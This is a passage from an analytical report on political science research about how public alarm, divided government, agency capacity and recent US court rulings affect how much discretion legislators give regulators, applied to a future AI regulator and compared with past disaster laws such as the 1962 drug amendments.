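The model predicts that legislators should tighten the limits on a regulator when the alarm is about capture and loosen them when it is about an unknown hazard, and this prediction can be used to tell the two views apart. If investigators find that a regulator skipped a test because the developer asked it to, legislators should restrict the regulator. If an AI model passes every required test and then causes a kind of harm nobody had thought to test for, they should give the regulator more room. The same accident might reveal both problems,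 in which case restricting the regulator and giving it more room are nearly equally bad for legislators in this example. However, an accident can hardly reveal a captured regulator if no regulator had the power to stop the release.

The model may understate the agency's errors, because it assumes that the agency sees the danger clearly, which it can't do if nobody understands AI. Suppose the agency has no limit on its choices but could misjudge the danger by up to 7 in either direction. Its expected loss is 9 + 7²/3, or 25.3, which is worse than the 21.3 from the legislators' inaccurate statute, not counting drafting. The two losses are equal when the agency could misjudge the danger by up to about 6.1. Supporters of delegation can reply that an agency can run tests and change its rules as it learns, while legislators would have to pass another law. This is a good reply only if the agency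 has the staff and access to learn quickly.

### How fear spreads

Legislators also judge how dangerous a technology is partly from how frightened other people seem. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how such fear can reinforce itself. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. Many also know little about the danger themselves, so they adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold, and those others may have done the same. Some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of fear then makes the danger come to mind more easily and seem more plausible. Activists, companies and officials can start this process deliberately, sometimes to draw attention to a real danger that the public has ignored.

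Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there before the area became a housing development with a school. The canal overflowed in 1976, and in 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read alarming newspaper stories and began to organize protests. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Carter followed within days. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. People who urged caution about the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

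Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, with $1.6 billion for cleaning up waste sites over five years. In polls, 80 percent of Americans supported prompt federal action. The EPA had been drafting an ambitious waste law since before the story became national news. According to the previous section, ready-made text makes a detailed law more likely. But text written by the agency that will carry out the law may well give that agency broad powers.

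According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no unusual health problems among the residents, yet Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the cleanup program by 1994. This is a problem for the argument from uncertainty, because widespread fear can persuade legislators that a hazard is much less predictable than it is, and the powers they grant may remain after the evidence behind that fear is discredited.

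Love Canal also shows why a broad emergency power can be the most visible action available. Officials declared emergencies within weeks of the protests, while the statute took two years. Kuran and Sunstein note that regulation can comfort people simply by making them feel that something is being done. Worried voters can easily understand a power to shut down a dangerous AI model, especially under a label like "kill switch", which one AI bill acquired in 2026. Two hundred pages of testing requirements might do more for safety but would reassure fewer people. An emergency power is also short enough to write and pass while the accident is still in the news, and the regulator can use it before anyone has designed a test. Companies may resist it less than fixed duties because an unused power costs them little. It also helps legislators who want to avoid blame, since voters will have a particular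 official to blame next time.

### Does the blame really move?

Voters might still blame legislators who delegate. Suppose that in the earlier example a legislator who delegates gets half the credit for success but keeps all the blame for failure. The expected loss is then 5.5 points, compared with 2 for writing the details, so delegation is a mistake. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they seemed better leaders. This is fairly good evidence against blame avoidance as a strategy for a president or a governor, but weaker evidence about a member of Congress, whose vote on a statute few people will remember.

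In 2013, Lavertu knew of no systematic evidence that conflict between legislators generally leads to more delegation. He reported that most scholars had moved toward models in which politicians care about policy results. He also gave a different explanation for vague post-scandal laws that doesn't depend on what voters think. Organized groups may want a vague statute because they expect the public to lose interest and the agency to settle the details quietly. Some observers thought the finance industry wanted a vague Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 for this reason.

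If companies expect the public to keep watching, they have less to gain from a second fight in front of the agency and may prefer to settle the matter in the statute. On Moe's account, safety groups, by contrast, want rigid laws most when they expect attention to fade. A brief alarm could therefore produce either a rigid law or a vague one, depending on which side has the votes. If serious AI accidents kept happening, companies would have less reason to hold out for vague wording because they could no longer count on the public to forget.

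## The view that politics, courts and agency capacity matter more than alarm

Public alarm may determine when legislators act on AI, but not how much discretion they give the regulator. Another group of scholars explains that discretion mainly by factors that an accident does not immediately change: who will run the agency, whether it can do the job, whether legislators have the staff to write a detailed law, and how judges will interpret that law.

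### Legislators trust their allies

The ally principle is the claim that legislators give more discretion to agencies whose aims are close to their own. Because US presidents choose the heads of most federal agencies, researchers usually test the principle by comparing periods when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress with periods of divided government.

Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 laws for discretion and found that divided government lowered it by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, after allowing for how complex each subject was and how unusual the views of the committee behind the bill were. That is more than a fifth of the average score of 18, and the same drop as adding two more types of constraint to an average law. Discretion also fell by nearly 2 points for every 10 points by which the president's opponents led in seats.

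Congress also gave agencies more discretion on complex subjects. Epstein and O'Halloran's example is airline safety. The work is technical, legislators get little credit for flights that land safely, and nearly everyone wants fewer crashes as long as the cost to airlines isn't prohibitive. AI safety is just as technical and thankless, but politicians seem to disagree much more about how much cost AI companies should bear.

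In Nixon's first term, a Democratic Congress gave the executive much more discretion than the number of Democratic seats would predict. Under Carter, whose own party controlled Congress, discretion was unusually low. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 during Nixon's first term, when the public was worried about pollution, so alarm may sometimes outweigh distrust between parties. Epstein and O'Halloran left public attention out of their statistical tests, so they can't conclude from their results that it matters less than party. Lavertu later compared the two.

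Studies of Congress can't show how a legislature's characteristics affect the laws it writes, because there is only one Congress. *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) therefore compares US states, using their 1995 and 1996 laws on Medicaid, the state-run public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Legislatures wrote more detailed laws when the party opposing the governor controlled both chambers, when legislators were more professional, and when they had no easy way to steer agencies after passing a law. Control of both chambers matters because a chamber held by the governor's party has little reason to limit the discretion of the governor's agencies.

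Huber and colleagues also suggest how an accident might matter. A governor should accept any bill that he or she prefers to the existing law. An accident that makes the existing law look inadequate increases the number of such bills, and a legislature united against the governor can choose the one it likes best. An accident may therefore help legislators who already distrusted the executive and wanted a tight law to get one.

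Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, returned to state Medicaid laws and also tested rival explanations, such as how competitive a state's elections were and whether party control had changed. Their separate case study of Michigan confirmed that divided government matters. Huber and colleagues say the theory can also be adapted to parliamentary systems. There the cabinet depends on the legislature's support, so a majority party has little reason to distrust the ministers who will carry out its laws. By this reasoning, a British government with a secure majority would leave its ministers more discretion over AI than an opposing Congress would leave a president.

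Because laws are the work of many people, MacDonald (2009), in *Lawmakers' Preferences for Bureaucratic Discretion*, studied the 173 amendments that individual senators offered to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and the 134 they offered to the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Of these, 64 would have cut the EPA's discretion and 40 would have cut that of the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He then used interest groups' ratings to measure how far each senator stood from the middle member of the committee that would oversee the agency.

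Senators who disagreed with the committee backed more amendments to cut the agency's discretion. MacDonald estimates that on clean air, a senator who agreed completely with the committee would back about 0.25 such amendments, and the most distant senator about 1.3. Belonging to the party opposed to the president made no significant difference on clean air and only a weak one on telecommunications. MacDonald studied just two bills and doesn't claim they are typical. Still, his results suggest that the ally principle applies to anyone who will influence the agency, not just the president.

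MacDonald's result is hard to reconcile with Epstein and O'Halloran's finding that Congress gives agencies more authority when the committee behind a bill has unusual views. They treat the committee as the agency's rival in filling in a law's details, while MacDonald treats it as the agency's supervisor. Each account can be true of different laws, so it is difficult to predict how an AI committee with strong views would affect a regulator's discretion.

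### Legislatures without the staff

Legislators who distrust an agency still need to know enough to write the rules themselves. Boushey and McGrath (2016) point out that most US states now have a part-time "citizen" legislature and a full-time, professional executive branch. These legislatures have to delegate, while Congress and the California legislature can choose when to delegate and keep control afterwards.

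California wrote fixed thresholds for computing power and revenue into its AI law, as one would expect of a professional legislature, though one law is weak evidence. An equally alarmed part-time legislature would probably have to copy California's text or hand the problem to an agency.

### Agencies that miss what they aim at

Unlike most models of delegation, the one in Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* doesn't assume that an agency can achieve what it sets out to do. The agency aims at a policy and misses by a random amount of at most Ω, with small misses likelier than large ones. As in the earlier model of an AI regulator, legislators lose the square of the distance between the outcome and what they want. The agency's errors then add Ω²/6 to their average loss, even if it wants exactly what they want. The added loss is 1.5 if the agency can miss by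 up to 3, and 6 if it can miss by up to 6.

Incompetence also makes an agency harder to control. The law in this model sets a range of permitted outcomes and a penalty for outcomes outside it. Politicians can see the outcome but not what the agency was trying to do, so they may punish an agency that tried to obey and spare one that ignored the law but produced a permitted outcome by luck. An error-prone agency therefore gains less by trying to comply. If penalties are modest, doubling the agency's largest possible error halves how far the threat of punishment can move it from its preferred policy. Legislators then have to give the agency more discretion in any law they pass, and they gain less from passing one.

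Huber and McCarty conclude in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) that politicians with weak agencies have little incentive to reform them or other institutions that good policy needs, such as courts. Weak agencies can therefore stay weak for a long time.

The argument applies to a small AI testing body like CAISI. If Congress ordered it to test every frontier model for biological and cyber risks within 30 days, the order would leave it very little discretion on paper. But if the tests were late or badly done, legislators couldn't tell whether the staff had neglected the job or never had the means to do it, and they would struggle to punish neglect without also punishing a lack of means.

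Legislators who see this problem can give the work to a larger agency, put duties directly on the developers, or pay for more staff. Congress provided money and powers together in the Superfund law, but hiring takes longer, as New York's AI office has found. After an accident, CAISI's new budget would probably be a better guide to what it can decide than the length of its mandate.

### What judges do with vague laws

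Three Supreme Court decisions, each by six votes to three, have changed what an agency can do with vague powers.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a law requiring the EPA to base limits on power plants' emissions on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the EPA decided that this system included moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency such a large power. Under what lawyers call the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic and political importance must now point to clear permission in the statute.

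From 1984, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. Legislators can still tell an agency to define a term, or use a word such as "appropriate" that leaves it a choice. Judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits legislators set and reasoned properly.

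In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a fund for phone and internet service argued that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power by letting the FCC set telecommunications companies' contributions without stating a maximum. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that Congress only has to give an agency a general policy to follow and boundaries to stay within.

Together, the rulings allow Congress to delegate broadly if it does so clearly. Legislators might respond to an AI accident by telling a regulator to "protect the public from dangerous AI". If the regulator used those words to stop the release of a model worth billions of dollars, the developer would argue that Congress never clearly granted that power. The developer might well win, because the regulator could no longer defend its reading just by showing that it was reasonable. A law stating that the regulator may halt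 the release of any covered model, and may decide by rule which models are covered, would give the regulator a much better chance of winning.

Drafters who want a strong regulator therefore have good reason to name its powers. A detailed law may give the regulator more usable discretion than a vague one. Companies now have more reason to prefer vague wording, since they can ask a judge to read it narrowly, so a short, broadly worded law passed after an accident could favor the industry.

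Public attention also seems to affect how judges treat agencies. In *Does Deference Depend on Distinction*, Fix (2014) studied 852 federal appeals court reviews of agency decisions from 1961 to 2002. He called an issue salient if at least 5 percent of Americans named it as the country's most important problem that year. On other issues, the political distance between the judges and the agency made no significant difference to who won. On salient issues, the agency's estimated chance of winning fell from about 36 percent when the two were perfectly aligned to under 10 percent when they were furthest apart.

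Fix had to infer most agencies' politics from the president who appointed their heads, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain. All his cases also predate the recent rulings. But judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute, which gives them more room to follow their own views, so the effect could be larger now. An AI regulator's powers might be weakest in court just when the public is most worried, unless the statute spells them out.

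### Who can fire the regulator

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

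The ruling almost certainly ends similar protections at other agencies, including the regulators of energy markets and consumer products, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). The justices did not decide whether it applies to the Federal Reserve. In a separate ruling the same day, they found that the administration had not let a Fed governor argue her case before firing her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

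FTC commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. When they were protected from dismissal, the commission's aims reflected the wishes of several presidents and Senates. Now a president can remove any commissioner who disagrees. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies assuming they would have some independence from the White House. Legislators who gave the FTC wide discretion over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which now extends to AI products, were trusting a more independent commission than today's.

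The Supreme Court's ruling against independent agencies may change less in practice than in law. The law firm Weil notes that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's priorities, though commissioners' protection from dismissal may have given the party out of power a voice. Another firm, Gibson Dunn, expects policy to swing more from one president to the next (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

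Legislators lose more when an agency's aims may change with the president, even if the average aim stays the same. In the earlier model of an AI regulator, their loss is 7.2 when the agency always aims 3 away from what they want. Suppose instead that the next president is equally likely to share their aims exactly or to aim 6 away, and that legislators must fix one limit in advance. The average aim is still 3 away, but their loss under the best limit rises to 12.3. Their loss under a detailed statute is 10.3, so they should write one even without public alarm.

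The justices' reasoning also affects how Congress could design an AI regulator. They treated the FTC's job of interpreting the "startlingly abstract" phrase "unfair or deceptive" as a sign that it holds executive power, which the president must control. Congress would therefore struggle to give a regulator wide discretion over private companies while keeping it independent of the president. But the justices distinguished the power to sue from work that only investigates and informs, and said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. Congress could perhaps make an AI testing body independent, but an agency that can stop a release would probably have to be under the president's control.

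### Fifty years of tighter control

Congress was binding agencies more tightly long before the public worried about AI. The US had divided government 20 percent of the time from 1900 to 1968 and 69 percent of the time from Nixon's election through Trump's first term, while the parties also moved further apart. *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang 2021) examines how this affected the content of significant regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008. Congress passed fewer of them but put more into each. The estimated number of separate commands to companies and others rose from 159 per Congress in 1969 to 258 in 2008.

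Agencies kept a role in enforcing or elaborating 88 percent of the commands, but Congress placed more limits on them and divided the work among more officials and bodies. Farhang and the political scientist Miranda Yaver built an index from the number of officials and bodies that each law put to work, the number of separate agencies, and how often their jobs overlapped. The index rose steeply as the parties polarized. They found it was higher under divided government even after allowing for other influences. A president who wants to change a policy divided this way has to get more people to go along.

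Private lawsuits are another way around a hostile president, because citizens and companies can enforce the law even if the agency won't. *Legislating for Litigation* found that Congress also writes more detail into laws that rely on lawsuits, so agencies have less to decide. An AI law of this kind might let people harmed by a model sue its developer under rules Congress had written out.

Epstein and O'Halloran's data fit the same pattern, since Congress kept delegating at about the same rate after World War II while it added constraints. A trend that continued through so many calm years can't be a reaction to alarm, but alarm could still have an additional effect. Farhang's figures also stop in 2008, before the current alarm about AI.

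### A Congress opposed to the president

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, under a Republican president. Huber and colleagues found that state laws were most detailed when both chambers opposed the executive in this way. Congress also has more staff and expertise than any state legislature. On this view, an AI law from the new Congress should bind the regulator more tightly than one from the previous Congress would have, regardless of the level of public alarm.

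The new Congress may not pass much AI legislation. President Trump already has wide discretion over AI without a statute and little reason to sign one that limits it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. An accident could change his mind, because he might prefer even a restrictive law to appearing to block a response. Republican senators could still insist on looser terms as long as the Senate keeps the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills.

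Democrats who think the president's appointees are too lenient would have no reason to limit the regulator's power to make rules stricter. They would probably focus on limiting its powers to relax them, such as waivers, exemptions and the choice not to act. The law would probably include fixed thresholds, deadlines with default rules that take effect if the regulator misses them, and rights for states or private citizens to sue. Because of the court rulings, Congress would probably make the powers it grants explicit. Democrats might also add quick appeals to a judge, out of worry that a president would use an emergency order against companies he dislikes. If MacDonald is right, Republican senators could also want to cut the regulator's discretion, because committees led by Democrats would oversee it.

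The 2008 financial crisis is the best reason to doubt these predictions. Despite distrust between the parties, a Democratic Congress took only weeks to approve a Republican administration's rescue plan, which gave the Treasury broad power. The ally principle probably holds best when legislators have months to bargain. If a dangerous AI system were spreading while they debated, they might have to rely on officials they would not otherwise trust.

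## What statistical studies find about public attention and delegation

Theories of delegation disagree about whether public attention increases or reduces discretion, and none gives the size of the effect. Lavertu has come closest to measuring it. He used Epstein and O'Halloran's delegation ratios, sorted 247 significant US laws from 1947 to 1992 into 19 issues, and matched each law with its issue's share of answers in Gallup's most-important-problem polls. Earlier studies had mostly counted newspaper stories or measured politicians' interest, so his was the first good measure of ordinary people's attention.

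### Subjects that always worry people

Lavertu calls eight of the 19 issues, including farming, transportation and banking, low-attention because almost nobody named them in a typical year between 1947 and 2004. On average, 36 percent of the provisions in laws on these issues delegated authority, compared with 25 percent in laws on the other eleven, high-attention issues. The 11-point gap grew to just over 12 points when he accounted for party control and how close the final House vote was.

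Lavertu has summarized this gap in two ways that don't match. The 2013 working paper reports 48 percent more delegating provisions in low-attention laws, probably by dividing the adjusted gap of 12 points by 25. The published version, *For fear of popular politics?* (Lavertu 2015), instead reports 48 percent fewer in high-attention laws. The article may use a different calculation, but the working paper's averages fall from 36 to 25 percent, a drop of only about 30 percent.

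These are some of the issues, with Lavertu's figures for each:

| Issue | Laws | Gallup share in a typical year | Provisions that delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign trade | 8 | 0% | 54% |
| Space, science, technology and communications | 6 | 0% | 42% |
| Energy | 8 | 0% | 40% |
| Banking, finance and domestic commerce | 11 | 0% | 30% |
| Environment | 20 | 0.2% | 47% |
| Health | 9 | 0.2% | 43% |
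| Labor, employment and immigration | 21 | 0.9% | 23% |
| Social welfare | 15 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Defense | 8 | 12% | 38% |
| Macroeconomics | 27 | 27% | 7% |

The size of the gap depends a lot on a few issues. Without macroeconomics, which includes taxes and the budget, the average for high-attention laws rises from 25 to 29 percent and the gap shrinks to 7 points. But health, the environment and education count as high-attention only because the share of people who named them in a typical year was just above zero. Their 36 laws average 45 percent, and moving them to the low-attention group would widen the gap to about 20 points. High-attention issues have less delegation either way, but the 11-point figure deserves little weight.

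A bigger problem is that the issues differ in more than public attention. Voters notice tax rates and Social Security payments, but legislators can also set both without scientific expertise. Part of the gap may therefore exist because these subjects are easy to legislate in detail, not because legislators are responding to voters. Pollution and disease are closer to AI because they involve technical hazards that can frighten people, and Congress delegated more on them than on most subjects that voters ignored.

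Only six of the 247 laws concern space, science, technology or communications. Ratios across the sample typically differ from the average by about 20 points, so the average of six laws is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Lavertu also had to assign each law to one main issue. Depending on its contents, an AI law could count as technology, commerce, defense or labor, whose averages run from 42 percent down to 23. The newest law in the sample dates from 1992, and Congress has since moved toward longer laws, which can lower the ratio.

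### A spike within one issue

An accident would raise public attention to AI suddenly and perhaps only for a while. It wouldn't make AI a subject like the economy, which about a quarter of people name in a typical year. The right comparison for AI is therefore between laws Congress passed on the same issue when the public was more worried about it and when the public was less worried.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress passed one tax law when 20 percent of people named the economy and another when 40 percent did, and that each law delegated authority in 5 percent of its provisions. Suppose it also passed one farm law when nobody named farming and another when 2 percent did, and that each of these delegated authority in 35 percent of its provisions. Pooling all four laws would suggest that attention greatly reduces delegation, but comparing the two laws on each subject would show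 no effect.

Researchers make the second kind of comparison with issue fixed effects, which give every issue its own starting level. Permanent differences between issues such as taxes and farming then drop out, and only changes within an issue can affect the estimate. When Lavertu did this, attention around the time Congress passed a law had no detectable relationship with delegation. The estimate was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.12. A rise of ten points in an issue's Gallup share went with 0.6 points more delegation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.8 points less to 3 points more. This is fairly strong evidence that a spike in attention does not, on its own, cause Congress to write much tighter laws.

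Lavertu got a similar result from a simpler test that included an issue's typical attention and its attention around enactment in the same model. Each extra point of typical attention went with about 1.4 points less delegation, and attention around enactment added nothing. He got a different result when he only divided issues into low and high attention, but it disappeared when he left out defense and macroeconomics.

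A study that Lavertu presented in 2013 found the same pattern in agency design. Congress was more likely to insulate agencies from political control on issues that regularly worried the public. The level of public worry when Congress created the agency made little or no further difference. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has had less room to insulate an AI regulator in this way.

The test may miss short alarms because Lavertu used yearly figures. Suppose an accident led 12 percent of people to name AI for two months and nobody named it for the rest of the year. The yearly average would be only 2 percent. He gave each law the highest yearly figure from the year before it passed to the year after, which helps when Congress is slow, but a short alarm is still averaged over a full year. Measuring attention this roughly will tend to make it look less important than it is.

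There are also few spikes in public attention to study among the low-attention issues, a group AI would have belonged to for most of its history. Lavertu points out that of the eight such issues, only energy ever worried the public much, during the oil shortages of the 1970s, and he had just eight energy laws. These data are therefore only a little help in understanding what Congress does when a neglected technical subject suddenly becomes frightening.

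### Attention before and after a law passes

Lavertu suspected that lobbyists and legislators anticipate how closely the public will watch an agency, as the finance industry may have done with the Dodd-Frank Act. One industry lobbyist said the act "fixed in place no more than 25 percent of the details." The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the agencies.

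Nobody recorded what lobbyists expected when each of the 247 laws passed, so Lavertu used the issue's average Gallup share over the next three years as a stand-in for what well-informed people had expected. He compared it with the average over the three years before the law passed.

Attention before a law passed had no detectable relationship with delegation on either low-attention or high-attention issues. The estimates for attention afterward were +2.00 for low-attention issues and −0.60 for high-attention ones, both statistically significant. When the Gallup share was four points higher in the three years after a law passed, delegation was roughly 8 points higher on low-attention issues and 2.4 points lower on high-attention ones. Both figures slightly overstate the change, because the model treats the ratio as if it could fall below zero. Averages over six years gave similar results.

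Taken literally, these estimates give opposite predictions for AI depending on whether it counts as a low-attention or a high-attention issue. Lavertu's rule would classify it as low-attention, since in most years since 1947 hardly anyone would have thought of it as a national problem. A lasting rise in concern would then go with much more delegation. If AI stays in the polls for decades, it will become a high-attention issue, and the same rise would go with slightly less delegation. Legislators' behavior seems unlikely to reverse when an issue crosses a cutoff that a researcher set at zero.

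The positive result for low-attention issues is the more doubtful one. It depends on comparisons among eight issues, too few for the standard errors to be reliable, and energy probably accounts for most of the variation. When Lavertu added issue fixed effects, the estimate fell from 2.00 to 1.21 with a standard error of 0.96, so the true effect could easily be zero. Later attention is also a poor measure of expected attention when a shock causes it. For an energy law passed in 1972, the public's reaction to the 1973 oil embargo would be counted as if it had been expected. Lobbyists can't predict accidents either.

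Public attention could also be a result of delegation instead of a cause. A law that leaves a controversial decision to an agency may keep the issue in the news when the agency makes that decision.

The negative result for high-attention issues is a little more robust. It disappeared with issue fixed effects but returned when Lavertu also left out defense and macroeconomics. In that model, a ten-point rise in later attention was associated with about 7 points less delegation, while a ten-point rise in attention in the three years before a law passed was associated with about 12 points more. These two effects may not show up in Lavertu's yearly figures around enactment because they partly cancel.

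### When the vote is close

Lavertu then asked whether the extra delegation after a period of public concern came from laws that divided Congress. He measured the closeness of a vote by dividing the House votes against a law by the votes for it, so a unanimous law scores 0 and a vote of 240 to 192 scores 0.8. For the high-attention issues, with issue fixed effects, his estimates imply the following for a ten-point rise in attention before the vote:

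- After a unanimous vote, delegation is 4.5 points lower, a result that could be due to chance.
- At the average margin on these issues, which is about 79 percent to 21, it hardly changes.
- After a vote of 240 to 192, it is about 11 points higher.

This is the best statistical support for the blame-avoidance theory, at least in part. The 2015 article similarly concludes that fear of future attention leads legislators to delegate if they are divided enough, but that they usually aren't, so attention generally goes with less delegation. In the working paper, however, the closeness of the vote changed only the effect of attention before a law passed, not the effect of attention afterward.

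Lavertu gives another explanation for the link between earlier attention and delegation. Important laws attract more public attention and are also more likely to create programs and agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran counted a provision that creates a program or agency as one that delegates. So Congress could respond to an AI accident by creating an agency with strictly limited powers, and the delegation ratio could still go up.

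An AI law in the next two years will probably need support from both parties. It would then pass by a wide margin, and Lavertu's results give little reason to expect extra delegation in a law that does. He acknowledges that his measure can miss disagreement, because a compromise can keep it from showing up in the final vote.

### Does party control still matter?

Lavertu's results also bear on the ally principle, which predicts less delegation under divided government. Using nearly the same laws, Epstein and O'Halloran had found that divided government reduces discretion by about 4 points. When Lavertu controlled for an issue's typical attention, delegation was 3 points higher under divided government, the opposite of the prediction, though the difference could be due to chance. With issue fixed effects, the difference was zero. He reports similar results when he uses Epstein and O'Halloran's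 full discretion score instead of the delegation ratio.

A more recent study, *Using Deep and Active Learning Classifiers to Identify Congressional Delegation* (Bussing, Lerner and Spell, 2022), also gives a smaller role to party control. It covers the two Congresses from 2007 to 2011, when Democrats controlled both chambers, first under a Republican president and then under a Democratic one. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize sections of bills that delegate to an agency. They repeatedly labeled by hand the sections it classified with the least confidence, then retrained it. This let them study far more text than anyone could code by hand.

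They found that differences between agencies, in ideology and in how independent they were by design, explained more of the variation in delegation than the change of president did. This suggests that legislators consider the agency as well as the president. However, the study covers only one change of president, and the financial crisis came in the same period, so it's hard to separate their effects. Huber and colleagues' comparison of US states remains good evidence that a legislature united against the executive writes tighter laws. But a forecast that the new Congress will tightly restrict an AI regulator because it distrusts the president is less certain than the theory suggests.

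### Other ways to measure control

Ringquist and colleagues studied four federal regulators from 1949 to 1996 and found that salience and complexity help predict whether Congress legislates to direct an agency. Lavertu notes that they measured salience from newspapers, so their results are about press attention and not necessarily voters' attention. The two studies are consistent if attention helps determine when Congress legislates, while the subject matter does more to determine how much the law delegates. Alarm would still have a significant effect in that case, since a regulator can't receive new powers or limits until legislators act.

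Legislators can also control an agency by making it account for its decisions. Koop (2011), in *Explaining the accountability of independent agencies*, examined the legal duties to report and provide information that Dutch politicians placed on 103 independent agencies. Agencies had more of these duties if they dealt with more salient issues or if their statutes were written when accountability itself was getting more attention.

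The study in effect separates alarm about a hazard from alarm about regulators. Its first result concerns which issues an agency handles and resembles Lavertu's standing differences. Its second is that politicians wrote stricter accountability rules at times when people were discussing whether independent agencies answered to anyone. This fits the earlier model of an AI regulator, in which suspicion of the agency reduced its discretion and greater concern about AI did not.

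*Measuring and explaining accountability* (Koop, 2011), a wider project, also compared competition authorities across many countries. Looking at a single policy area avoids much of the problem of comparing tax laws with farm laws. Salience strongly predicted both the accountability duties politicians imposed and those agencies adopted voluntarily. Politicians imposed fewer duties where more parties or institutions had to agree to a law. So public attention may lead an AI regulator to publish more about its work even if no law requires it. But reporting is one of the weaker limits on discretion, since a regulator could have to give evidence to legislators every month and still decide for itself which models to test and which to stop.

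### A newer test from Europe

The most useful later test is *Constraining the European Commission to please the public* (Ershova, Yordanova and Khokhlova, 2023), which covers 789 EU laws from 2009 to 2019, though missing poll data reduced the main analysis to 433. The researchers used Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's learning algorithm to identify articles that empower or constrain the Commission, the EU's executive, and calculated a discretion score between 0 and 1 from the results. They then compared laws within the same policy area, as Lavertu did with issue fixed effects, and controlled for changes that affected all policy areas in a given year.

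A ten-percentage-point rise in an issue's salience two years before a law was associated with about 2.6 points less discretion for the Commission. A similar rise in how evenly the public was divided was associated with about 1 point less. The number of civil society groups that had registered an interest in the policy made no detectable difference.

This result does not necessarily contradict Lavertu's finding that a spike has no effect, because the two studies measured different things. Ershova and colleagues calculated salience from the share of people who gave a pollster an opinion instead of answering "don't know" or refusing. Someone can have an opinion about fishing rules without being alarmed. Ershova and colleagues call the salience result provisional, partly because it stopped being statistically significant when they filled in the missing poll data with estimates.

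A more robust result was that the Commission got less discretion when more people opposed a larger role for the EU in a policy area. Ten points more opposition was associated with about 1.3 points less discretion, and this relationship held in every check. The explanation is that the Commission usually wants more integration than voters do, so legislators who fear voters' reactions give it less discretion.

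Alarm about AI could well reduce opposition to EU action, because frightened people may want the EU to do more. Suppose an accident raised the salience of AI by 10 points and cut opposition to EU action by 20. By these estimates, the rise in salience would reduce the Commission's discretion by 2.6 points, and the fall in opposition would increase it by about the same amount. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its powers after an accident may depend as much on whether Europeans want Brussels to handle AI as on how frightened they are.

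## What laws passed after disasters gave and withheld

Lavertu's data can show that 30 percent of a law's provisions delegate power, but not which powers Congress handed over and which choices it kept. Finding that out requires reading the laws. Six laws passed after disasters, five American and one Japanese, can be compared fairly by asking the same questions about each: how long it took to pass, what legislators decided themselves, what they left to the regulator, and whether people blamed the regulator for the disaster.

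### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distrusted the manufacturer's safety data and kept asking for more. The company gave up its application once the harm became clear in late 1961, according to Global Health NOW. President Kennedy signed a new drug law on October 10, 1962, about eleven months after the news from Europe.

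Before 1962, according to the FDA, a manufacturer could sell a new drug if the agency did not act within 60 days, so a dangerous drug could reach the market because a reviewer was slow. Congress ended that rule and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. They had to provide "substantial evidence", which *Public Law 87-781* (1962) defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Congress did not specify how many trials a company must run, on how many patients, or how large the benefit must be, and the FDA has since set those requirements.

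The agency also gained authority over how companies make drugs. Under the section on withdrawing approvals, which Congress rewrote in 1962, the government can in effect issue an emergency order, suspending a drug's approval at once if it finds an "imminent hazard" to public health (*P.L. 75–717* (1938), the basic drug act as later amended).

Nobody could fairly blame the FDA for the thalidomide disaster. Margaret Hamburg, a later head of the agency, credits Kelsey's vigilance with sparing the country (Hamburg, in *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*). FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* traces the law largely to hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding since 1959, before the alarm over thalidomide. Kefauver's original bill also controlled drug prices, but those provisions did not survive, as FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*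 notes. The alarm helped pass the parts of the bill that were relevant to thalidomide.

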